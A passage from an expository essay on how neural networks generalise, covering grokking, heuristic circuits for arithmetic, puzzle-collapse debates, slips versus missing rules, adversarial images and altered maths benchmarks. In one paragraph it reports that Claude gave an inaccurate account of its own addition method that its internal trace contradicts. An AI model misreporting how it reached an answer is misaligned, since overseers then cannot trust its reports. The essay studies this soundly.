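For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training answers. Its training loss fell just as well without the five frequencies, so it was not yet relying on them. From then until about pass 9,400, the training loss without them rose and the loss with only them began to fall, as the network came to rely on the rule. Its test loss barely changed during this period, then dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000 as the memorised material disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the drop was delayed because noise from the memorised answers had swamped the output of the rule until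 then.

So the test score jumped suddenly at the end of a gradual change. The network's weights shrank throughout that change, which suggests that weight decay caused it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

### Why the rule replaces the table

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two *circuits*, parts of the network that each carry out one method. One memorises the training cases and the other applies the rule. Training keeps lowering the loss by making right answers score further above wrong ones, which usually takes larger weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. The circuit that reaches a given score with smaller weights is more *efficient*, and training gradually shifts towards it. Grokking happens when the circuit that applies the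 rule is more efficient but slower to learn.

The memorising circuit has to store every new training instance, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The circuit for the rule handles new instances without any change. There should therefore be a critical training set size above which the rule circuit becomes more efficient than the memorising one.

This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network that has already found the rule should lose it if it continues training on a small enough part of the table, which nobody had reported. They trained networks on the whole addition table, continued on subsets of various sizes, and found a sharp threshold in subset size. Below it, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move the threshold, as they had also predicted. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 new runs ended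 with partial accuracy, apparently with a mixture of the two circuits.

The network had a rule that got every instance in the subset right, yet training replaced it with a lookup table. This is strong evidence for the efficiency account, and it also limits the general-rule view. Under these conditions training selects the most efficient solution, and the rule is the most efficient only when there is enough data. Varma and colleagues suggest that the same selection for efficiency may help explain why networks that could memorise real photos generalise instead.

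Weight decay is an incomplete explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run did not use it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias that acts more slowly.

A network can generalise without first memorising its training set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division, and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small networks generalised without delay, including some with enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger ones memorised faster, so they tended to grok, meaning that they generalised only some time after memorising. Consistent delays began at roughly the size where the two times were equal. A larger modulus gives a larger table, which takes longer to memorise, so Song and Ye predicted that above a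 modulus of about 168 no size of network would show a delay every time. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay every time.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also controlled the delay in *Omnigrok*, inducing grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminating it on arithmetic tables. Grokking is therefore useful mainly because the network memorises first and learns the rule later, so researchers can watch the rule replace memorisation. A network that generalises from the start may have found just as good a rule.

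### Beyond small tables

One objection is that these tasks are small and closed. The network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, and the researchers could test it on every pair they had left out of training, which makes the evidence unusually clean. But the network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so they could not test whether its rule extends to larger numbers. The rule is also exact and compact, and there is probably no such rule for recognising a cat or judging an argument.

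Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, so there may be no sharp change from one method to another. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. These limits largely remain, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, still treats grokking as the setting where such measures have worked most completely.

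The evidence from language models is weaker. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They matched groups of training texts with similar test questions. Scores on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. This happened at different times for different groups, so the model as a whole had no single moment of grokking. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, and the routes taken by different texts became more alike over the same period. Li and colleagues interpret this as a move from memorising towards shared methods.

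That interpretation is uncertain because OLMoE, unlike the arithmetic networks, kept training on new text. The later gains may come from that text rather than from reworking what it had already memorised. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues gave each saved version some extra training before testing it, which makes it hard to tell what the original training had achieved.

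Muckatira and colleagues trained much smaller language models, with 35 to 130 million adjustable numbers, and tested them on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not. For five grammatical patterns, the models generally reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first and on the unfamiliar ones later. Their success on unfamiliar phrases shows that they had learned something that applies beyond the phrases in the training text. The delay is harder to interpret, because the familiar phrases are probably more common and so may be easier anyway. The researchers also chose patterns where they could measure a change, and left out a sixth that showed no delay.

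Even after a clear case of grokking, a network may not have learned the full rule. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that chain two facts together, such as the birth year of a person's wife. They left 2,000 of the facts out of the chained training questions. After very long training, the networks could also answer chained questions about those facts, and the intermediate answer (the wife) could be read from their middle layers.

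He and colleagues then taught the networks 2,000 new facts. When a new fact came first in the chain, the networks could often use it straight away. When it came second, they found the right intermediate answer but failed to take the last step. Networks trained on a different mix of questions showed the same late jump in test score, but the intermediate answer did not appear inside them, and they could not combine new facts with old ones at all. A general rule for chaining facts would work wherever the new fact came, so even the better networks had learned only the first half of the rule in a form that carried over to new facts. The experiments used an unusual type of transformer that reuses the same layers, so ordinary ones may behave differently.

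## The view that trained systems hold many partial rules

People who hold the partial-rules view expect most trained systems to be like He and colleagues' networks, which had learned only part of a rule. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that is right on part of the input range, such as "if both numbers end in 5, the sum ends in 0". This one works for pairs that never appeared in training, so it isn't just a memory of past answers. But it applies to only one pair in a hundred and gives only the last digit, which leaves it far short of a rule for addition.

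A system with enough heuristics could do well on new sums without having either the rule or a table of answers. On this view, it is more useful to ask how much of the range of sums the heuristics cover together than whether the system learned the rule or memorised answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) similarly argue that compact, rule-like circuits coexist with memorised text and shallow heuristics in the same language model, so the question is which of these handles a given task.

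### A bag of heuristics

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examines the internal workings of four language models as they complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The paper focuses mostly on Llama3-8B, which receives each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol rather than as separate digits.

The researchers used *activation patching* to find which neurons matter for arithmetic. A neuron is one small unit in a network, and its activation is the strength of its response to the current input. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one neuron's activation with its value from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's preference then moved from 158 towards 38, the neuron mattered. When they kept about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, and held the rest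 at their average values, the model still got the arithmetic right.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a certain remainder or certain digits. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers from 130 to 165. Then 158 is the only answer whose score all three raise. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one pattern of this kind.

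Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that the heuristic covers, and fell less on other prompts. The model still got most of the covered prompts right, partly because several other heuristics apply to each one. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the researchers switched off neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a given prompt. Switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage.

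In saved versions of Pythia, the heuristics build up gradually through training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. The grokking networks, by contrast, memorised a table first. But Nikankin and colleagues defined the pattern types by looking for ones people can recognise, and they acknowledge that this approach could miss other kinds of structure.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, computed a single sum. They built a substitute for parts of the model from *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features affected which others.

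To add 36 and 59, the model uses separate paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to one for "the sum is near 92". Another finds the last digit, using a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

A companion paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread tested this account by suppressing features in the model. With the "ends in 6" feature suppressed, the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths therefore seem to be separate, although the account of the last digit is incomplete.

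When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the trace showed no such step. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, which is a separate skill from adding.

The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no sum, such as citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. So a heuristic that covers a small part of arithmetic can still work in a wide range of settings.

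Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this more systematically by giving three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the form. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of multiplications written as code, 75.4% of those written as symbols and 65.3% of those written as word problems. Yet a small set of neurons was important in all three forms, and performance collapsed without them.

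The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the additions and subtractions. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different one. The high repair rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the copied activations came from a run that had already reached the right answer. The repair shows that the same neurons carry the answer in each form, but the original fault could have occurred earlier, for example when the model picked out the numbers from a word problem. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between forms. In Llama-3-8B, an average of only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms.

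### When heuristics add up to a rule

A defender of the general-rule view can object that enough heuristics, properly combined, are a rule. The school method of addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but it counts as a rule because its parts together work for every pair of numbers.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case that supports this objection. Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in one layer help add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

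The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle of a certain size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains this as a set of small remainder problems. For 6 + 8 = 14, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. Larger circles, up to size 100, separate 14 from 24 and 34. Using several circles also helps to tell close answers apart, as in Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that track odd and even, the model shifted towards neighbouring wrong answers.

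In Nanda and colleagues' network, the circles clearly formed a rule. A neuron that responds to every fifth number may look like an isolated heuristic when examined alone, but be part of such a rule. This weakens the inference from "each neuron does something simple" to "the model has no rule". There is still a case for heuristics, because Anthropic's researchers found important features that circles cannot describe, such as one for sums beginning with 9, in their companion paper.

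The method Feucht and colleagues found also seems to have a limited range. When they copied the internal sum from a month question into an addition prompt, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The internal sum in month questions apparently doesn't specify the hundreds digit, which causes no errors when every sum is small.

### Memorising rare cases

Arithmetic has a short rule that covers every case, so memorised answers are at best a temporary substitute for learning it. Many other tasks have no such rule, and memorisation can improve accuracy on new cases in those tasks. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. A few subpopulations are common, and a *long tail* are rare. Many of the rare ones appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ examples.

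Suppose that nothing else in the data reveals the label of such a single example. The only way to get it right is to memorise it, which Feldman defines by comparing training with and without the example:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[h'(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is a model trained on the full set, $h'$ is one trained without example $i$, and $y_i$ is the label given to $x_i$. A value near 1 means the model gets the label right only because it was trained on that example.

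Whether memorising the example helps depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the frequency is around $1/n$, similar cases will probably turn up later and the memorised label will help with them. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising gains almost nothing. One example cannot show which situation applies, so a learner that wants the useful cases has to memorise the useless ones too. Feldman proves that

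$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{best possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples not fitted}]$$

where $\tau_1$ depends only on $n$ and on how the frequencies are spread.

Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and $n=50{,}000$ training examples, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these examples gets a tenth of them right, so its error rises by about $0.17\times0.9\times0.47\approx0.07$, or seven percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

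Feldman and Zhang tested the idea on real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining a network without each example in turn would take far too long, so they developed a faster way to estimate how much each training example affects the network's answers on that example and on each test example. The networks had memorised outliers and wrongly labelled examples, as expected, but also examples that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Each of these memories works like a heuristic that applies to very few cases.

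This is good evidence that some memorisation helps, but not that all of it does. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that some memorised rare examples have no significant effect on any test case. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

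### Where the failures fall

People who hold the narrow-solution view can object that a collection of heuristics must fail somewhere. This is probably right over an unlimited range, but over a limited range the heuristics may cover every case. The method for 36 + 59, for example, works only if the estimate of the sum is less than 5 away from the true value. That is easy for two-digit numbers, but for five-digit numbers it means an error of less than one part in 2,000. A model whose estimate stayed as rough would get the last digit right and miss by a multiple of ten.

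The three views therefore predict different patterns of failure. A system with the full rule should not regularly fail in any part of its range. A narrow solution should fail wherever the feature it depends on changes. A system with many partial rules should succeed on plenty of unfamiliar inputs, and its failures should cluster where those rules conflict or where one of the steps it needs works over a shorter range than the others.

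Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found clusters of the first kind. They asked seven language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the sizes of the units, the correct answer depends on the sign of

$$m=\log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2}+\log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

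For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first term is 1.96 and the second is −2, so $m$ is −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger. Changing 110 to 130 makes $m$ positive, so 130 cm is larger. In both cases the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit. A system that weighs only which number is larger and which unit is larger will therefore answer both questions the same way and get one of them wrong.

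Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. A system that converted units imprecisely would also be less accurate on close pairs, so the researchers checked what best predicted the models' preferences. When one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, compared metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true value of $m$ explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76%. This is strong evidence against conversion to a common unit as the main method, at least for short answers without written reasoning.

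The month questions are an example of one step working over a shorter range than another. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions in which the starting month's number plus the number of months to add totalled up to 96. The model got every question right when the total was 12 or less, but only 36.3% overall. Further training on totals up to 24 raised this to 71.9%, with most of the gain on totals up to 36. A narrow solution would also produce this pattern, but Feucht and colleagues had found that when the model named the wrong month, its internal sum was still correct in 63% of their tests. This means the addition often worked and the error came from converting the sum back to a month.

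One result counts against the simplest form of the partial-rules view, in which a system fails on inputs that too few of its heuristics cover. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones matched more heuristic neurons, but those neurons together contributed slightly less to the correct answer. The number of heuristics that apply to an input is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will get it right.

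## Does one failure after a small change show that no rule was learned?

People who know long division still make mistakes, and we don't usually infer from one mistake that they never learned it. Yet many people draw that conclusion about a language model when it solves a problem but fails a slightly altered version, as often happens with reworded school mathematics. The conclusion follows from a single failure if having a rule means being right on every input in its range, but by that standard a person who makes one mistake in long division doesn't have the rule either.

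In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker produces on a given occasion. A *slip* is an error in applying a rule that the system has. In this looser sense, a system has a rule if its procedure would always give the right answer when every step is carried out correctly.

A failure can also have causes outside the system. The change may have made the task harder, as when 12 × 3 becomes 4,712 × 389, or the test may be faulty. Repeating the test should give different results depending on the cause.

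| Explanation | Same question, many tries | Where else failures appear |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Wrong nearly every time, often in the same way | Other questions with the same change, even short ones |
| Slip | Sometimes right, with varying errors | Any question, but more often on long ones |
| Harder task | Right less often than before the change | Unaltered questions of equal difficulty |
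| Faulty test | Never marked right | Every system, including a correct solver |

BERT's below-chance scores on the hard HANS pairs fit the first row. Occasional success is weaker evidence for a rule, since a model that guesses between two answers is also right about half the time.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute over this inference began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules.

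| Puzzle | Task | Approximate size at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry pairs of actors and agents in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
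| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | 30 blocks |

Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a single illegal move failed the attempt. Accuracy dropped to almost zero at a size that varied somewhat between models. Near that point the models also wrote less working, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity. The essay *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* replied that people who interpret such tests often ignore mundane explanations in favour of the hypothesis they are testing.

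### Impossible puzzles and output limits

One clearly correct criticism came from Lawsen (2025), who pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the original tests included River Crossing cases with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and scored them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version. They also replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists, so the correction does not change their main result.

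Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable cases only. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple routine works with a boat that size. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Pairs always travel together, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. It had little trouble with boats for two, including in the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested failed to solve.

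Lawsen's other main criticism was that long Hanoi solutions don't fit in the space a model has for its answer. At about 10 *tokens* (short pieces of text) per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. His revised argument is that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit, and he quotes one that did so.

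The position of the errors counts against running out of room as the main explanation. A model that only stopped early would leave a list of legal moves, but with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer ran out of room. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Their method removes the need for a long answer, but the total number of moves stays the same, so the model has just as many chances to make a mistake.

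Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues respond that such programs are probably in the training data. Both points are fair. The models can state the rule, but stating a method is a separate skill from carrying it out. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 also suggests this.

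### How slips produce a collapse

Suppose a model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It completes a puzzle of $n$ disks with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With $p=0.995$, the chance of making every move correctly is 86% for five disks, 53% for seven, 28% for eight, 8% for nine and under 1% for ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant rate of one slip in 200 moves is enough to make the success rate collapse. *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, is sceptical of the models but concedes that many people also fail with eight disks.

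Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its top-ranked token. The model then failed at eight disks, whereas with the usual randomness it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. So random choice was not the cause, but slips can also come from small errors in the network's calculations, which will recur whenever the input is the same.

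Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that errors of this kind build up as the text gets longer, until they tip the output to a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate $r$, and a number $q$ that reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When $q=2$, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ simplifies to

$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

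If accuracy is 50% at 100 moves, this formula gives 94% at 50 moves and 16% at 200. If slips were independent, accuracy would fall more gently, from 71% at 50 moves to 25% at 200.

Raju and Netrapalli asked three models for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied a simple recipe for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the decline matched their curve. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many declines, so the match is only moderate evidence for their mechanism. The supplied recipe matters more, because it means the models did not fail for lack of a method.

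The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it worked when the prompt made the model follow a set procedure digit by digit. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without such a prompt the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would fit the partial-rules view.

Apple's researchers also gave the models an algorithm for Hanoi, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers took this as further evidence of a reasoning failure. It is at least as good evidence that the models already knew the method and failed to carry it out, since supplying a missing rule should have helped. The researchers got the same result on Checker Jumping, but the algorithm there was a trial-and-error search through possible moves, so following it would have taken a lot of work anyway.

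A constant slip rate does not explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If it succeeded 95% of the time, it slipped about once in 600 moves, and at that rate it would complete the 11 moves of three-pair River Crossing 98% of the time. It failed, typically around move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the model had learned a method for Hanoi but not for River Crossing. A constant slip rate also doesn't explain why models sometimes went wrong before move 50 in Hanoi with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, though single runs could differ that much by chance.

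Newer models also collapse, but at sizes that depend on the puzzle. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from late 2025, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. They argue that a system with a real algorithm would decline gradually, so a sudden drop points to heuristics. But their paper also uses the formula $p^L$ for the chance of completing $L$ steps when each is correct with probability $p$, and this predicts a sharp drop from occasional slips alone. They also found that gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others, which is better evidence that the models use separate, partial methods.

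### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A similar question arises when a model gets a fact wrong. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which Calderon and Yona summarised for Google that August, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counts a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. It counts the fact as known only if the model is usually right on four questions, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction is where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

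Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds in either of two formats, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. Still, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions were asked in the original direction, and 74% when they were reversed.

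Rephrasing a question without reversing it had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. The failures were concentrated in reversed questions and rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. But it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited.

Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise links that they failed to produce. By writing out their reasoning, reasoning models also recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, compared with 5–20% of those they had not stored. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) attributes such gains partly to the model writing down related facts, which make the right answer easier to retrieve.

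Even consistent failure on one form of a question does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. Calderon and colleagues took eight answers to each question, and a model could get most of them wrong while still storing the fact.

### Adversarial examples

Image networks make mistakes that are much harder to explain as slips. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a system get it wrong. People usually find the change by searching for the one that most increases the system's error. In an example from Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy (2014), a network correctly labels a photo of a panda, but labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to see. The network gives the altered image the same wrong label every time. That image is no harder for a person to label and the test is sound, so the network evidently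 isn't using the rule people use. Go programs have comparable weaknesses, which attackers find by playing against them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether such a network has learned only accidents of its training photos. They took each training photo in CIFAR-10, picked a class at random, changed the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the photo to that class, and gave the photo that label. A photo that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat", so most of the labels in the new training set looked wrong.

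They trained a new network from scratch on these photos alone and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for normal training. The only consistent link between the training photos and their labels was the tiny pixel changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photos of each class.

A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that visible features introduced by the pixel changes explain the result. The researchers gave every class the label of the next class in a fixed order, so all the dogs, for example, were labelled "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero. The network trained on these images still got 43.7% of ordinary photos right.

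So brittle features in real data, like the imagined red pixel, can generalise to new photos from the same source. A failure on an adversarial example therefore shows that a network hasn't learned the human rule, but not that it overfits. Some adversarial examples, however, contain no useful patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed some of this kind, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about ordinary photos.

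### Separating a missing rule from a slip

When a model fails a long altered problem, the most direct test is to give it the same problem one step at a time, starting each step from a correct position. A model that has the rule should get nearly every step right, while one that lacks it should keep failing at the steps where the rule matters. *LEAD* (2026) uses this set-up for Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the best strategy in the prompt. The model must write both its move and the resulting position, so the researchers can distinguish a bad move from a good move whose resulting position was recorded incorrectly.

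Voting gives another test. If a model slips once in 200 moves, taking a majority vote of three independent tries at each move would cut the error rate to about one in 13,000 and raise the chance of completing eight disks from 28% to 98%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this idea to 20 disks, which need just over a million moves, by giving each model call a single step and taking votes. The system made no errors, but it had the strategy in its prompt. The result therefore shows that models can carry out the rule reliably in small pieces, but not that they would have found it themselves.

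Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a step wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way, a majority vote over three tries is wrong about 65% of the time. More votes raise that error rate, and voting can't correct the label of an adversarial image that the model gets wrong in the same way on every try.

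## How language models cope with altered questions

An *altered question* has new names, numbers, wording or layout, but the same method still solves it. A model should make occasional slips about as often on these questions as on the originals, so although a small drop in accuracy may be luck, a large drop across hundreds of questions suggests that the model has not learned the rule, the altered questions are harder, or the test is faulty.

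### New names and new numbers

The best-known test of this kind is based on GSM8K, a collection of over 8,000 school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. A question about Ana buying 6 boxes of 4 pencils, for example, would become one about any child buying $x$ boxes of $y$ pencils. Conditions on the blanks kept the answers sensible, for instance by ensuring that divisions came out whole. The researchers filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. They kept the new numbers close to the original range to keep the arithmetic easy.

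Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were among the best at the time. When only the names changed, scores stayed fairly close to those on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them further. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals than on a typical altered set, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B and larger for Gemma2-9B. Scores also varied across the 50 altered sets, even though every set needed the same reasoning. The gap between the best and worst sets was over 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers suspected that the models were matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning.

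The smaller effects are weak evidence for this, because a set of 100 questions gives a noisy score. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right. The standard deviation of its score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{100}}\approx0.036$$

or 3.6 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 16 points, so luck alone could produce gaps of 12 and 15. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck, because scores vary less when a model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others. Part of the gap may therefore be real.

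The originals are also just one set of 100 questions, so a drop of three or four points for one model means little. A drop in 21 of 25 models is more striking, because it would happen about once in 2,000 times if each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the altered questions. But all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those are slightly easier than the altered versions, perhaps because their numbers are rounder, then nearly every model will drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as an explanation, meaning that the training data included test questions or their answers. This could also affect most models at once.

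### An irrelevant sentence

The models' accuracy fell by up to 65% when Mirzadeh and colleagues added statements that seemed relevant to the questions but had no bearing on the answers. Luck cannot explain this drop. In the pencil question, for example, the added statement might be that three of the pencils are shorter than the rest. The models still struggled when the prompt included several worked solutions to the same question, or to other questions with similar irrelevant statements.

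Mirzadeh and colleagues think one reason is that the problems in the training data contained only the information needed to solve them. A model could do well by using every number in the question, much as BERT did well on ordinary sentence pairs by checking for shared words. An irrelevant number makes that shortcut fail. But people who have done a lot of school problems may have the same habit, and may wonder why a question mentions short pencils. The size of the drop is strong evidence that the models of 2024 handled such questions badly, but a comparison with people would show how much of the drop comes from the questions being misleading.

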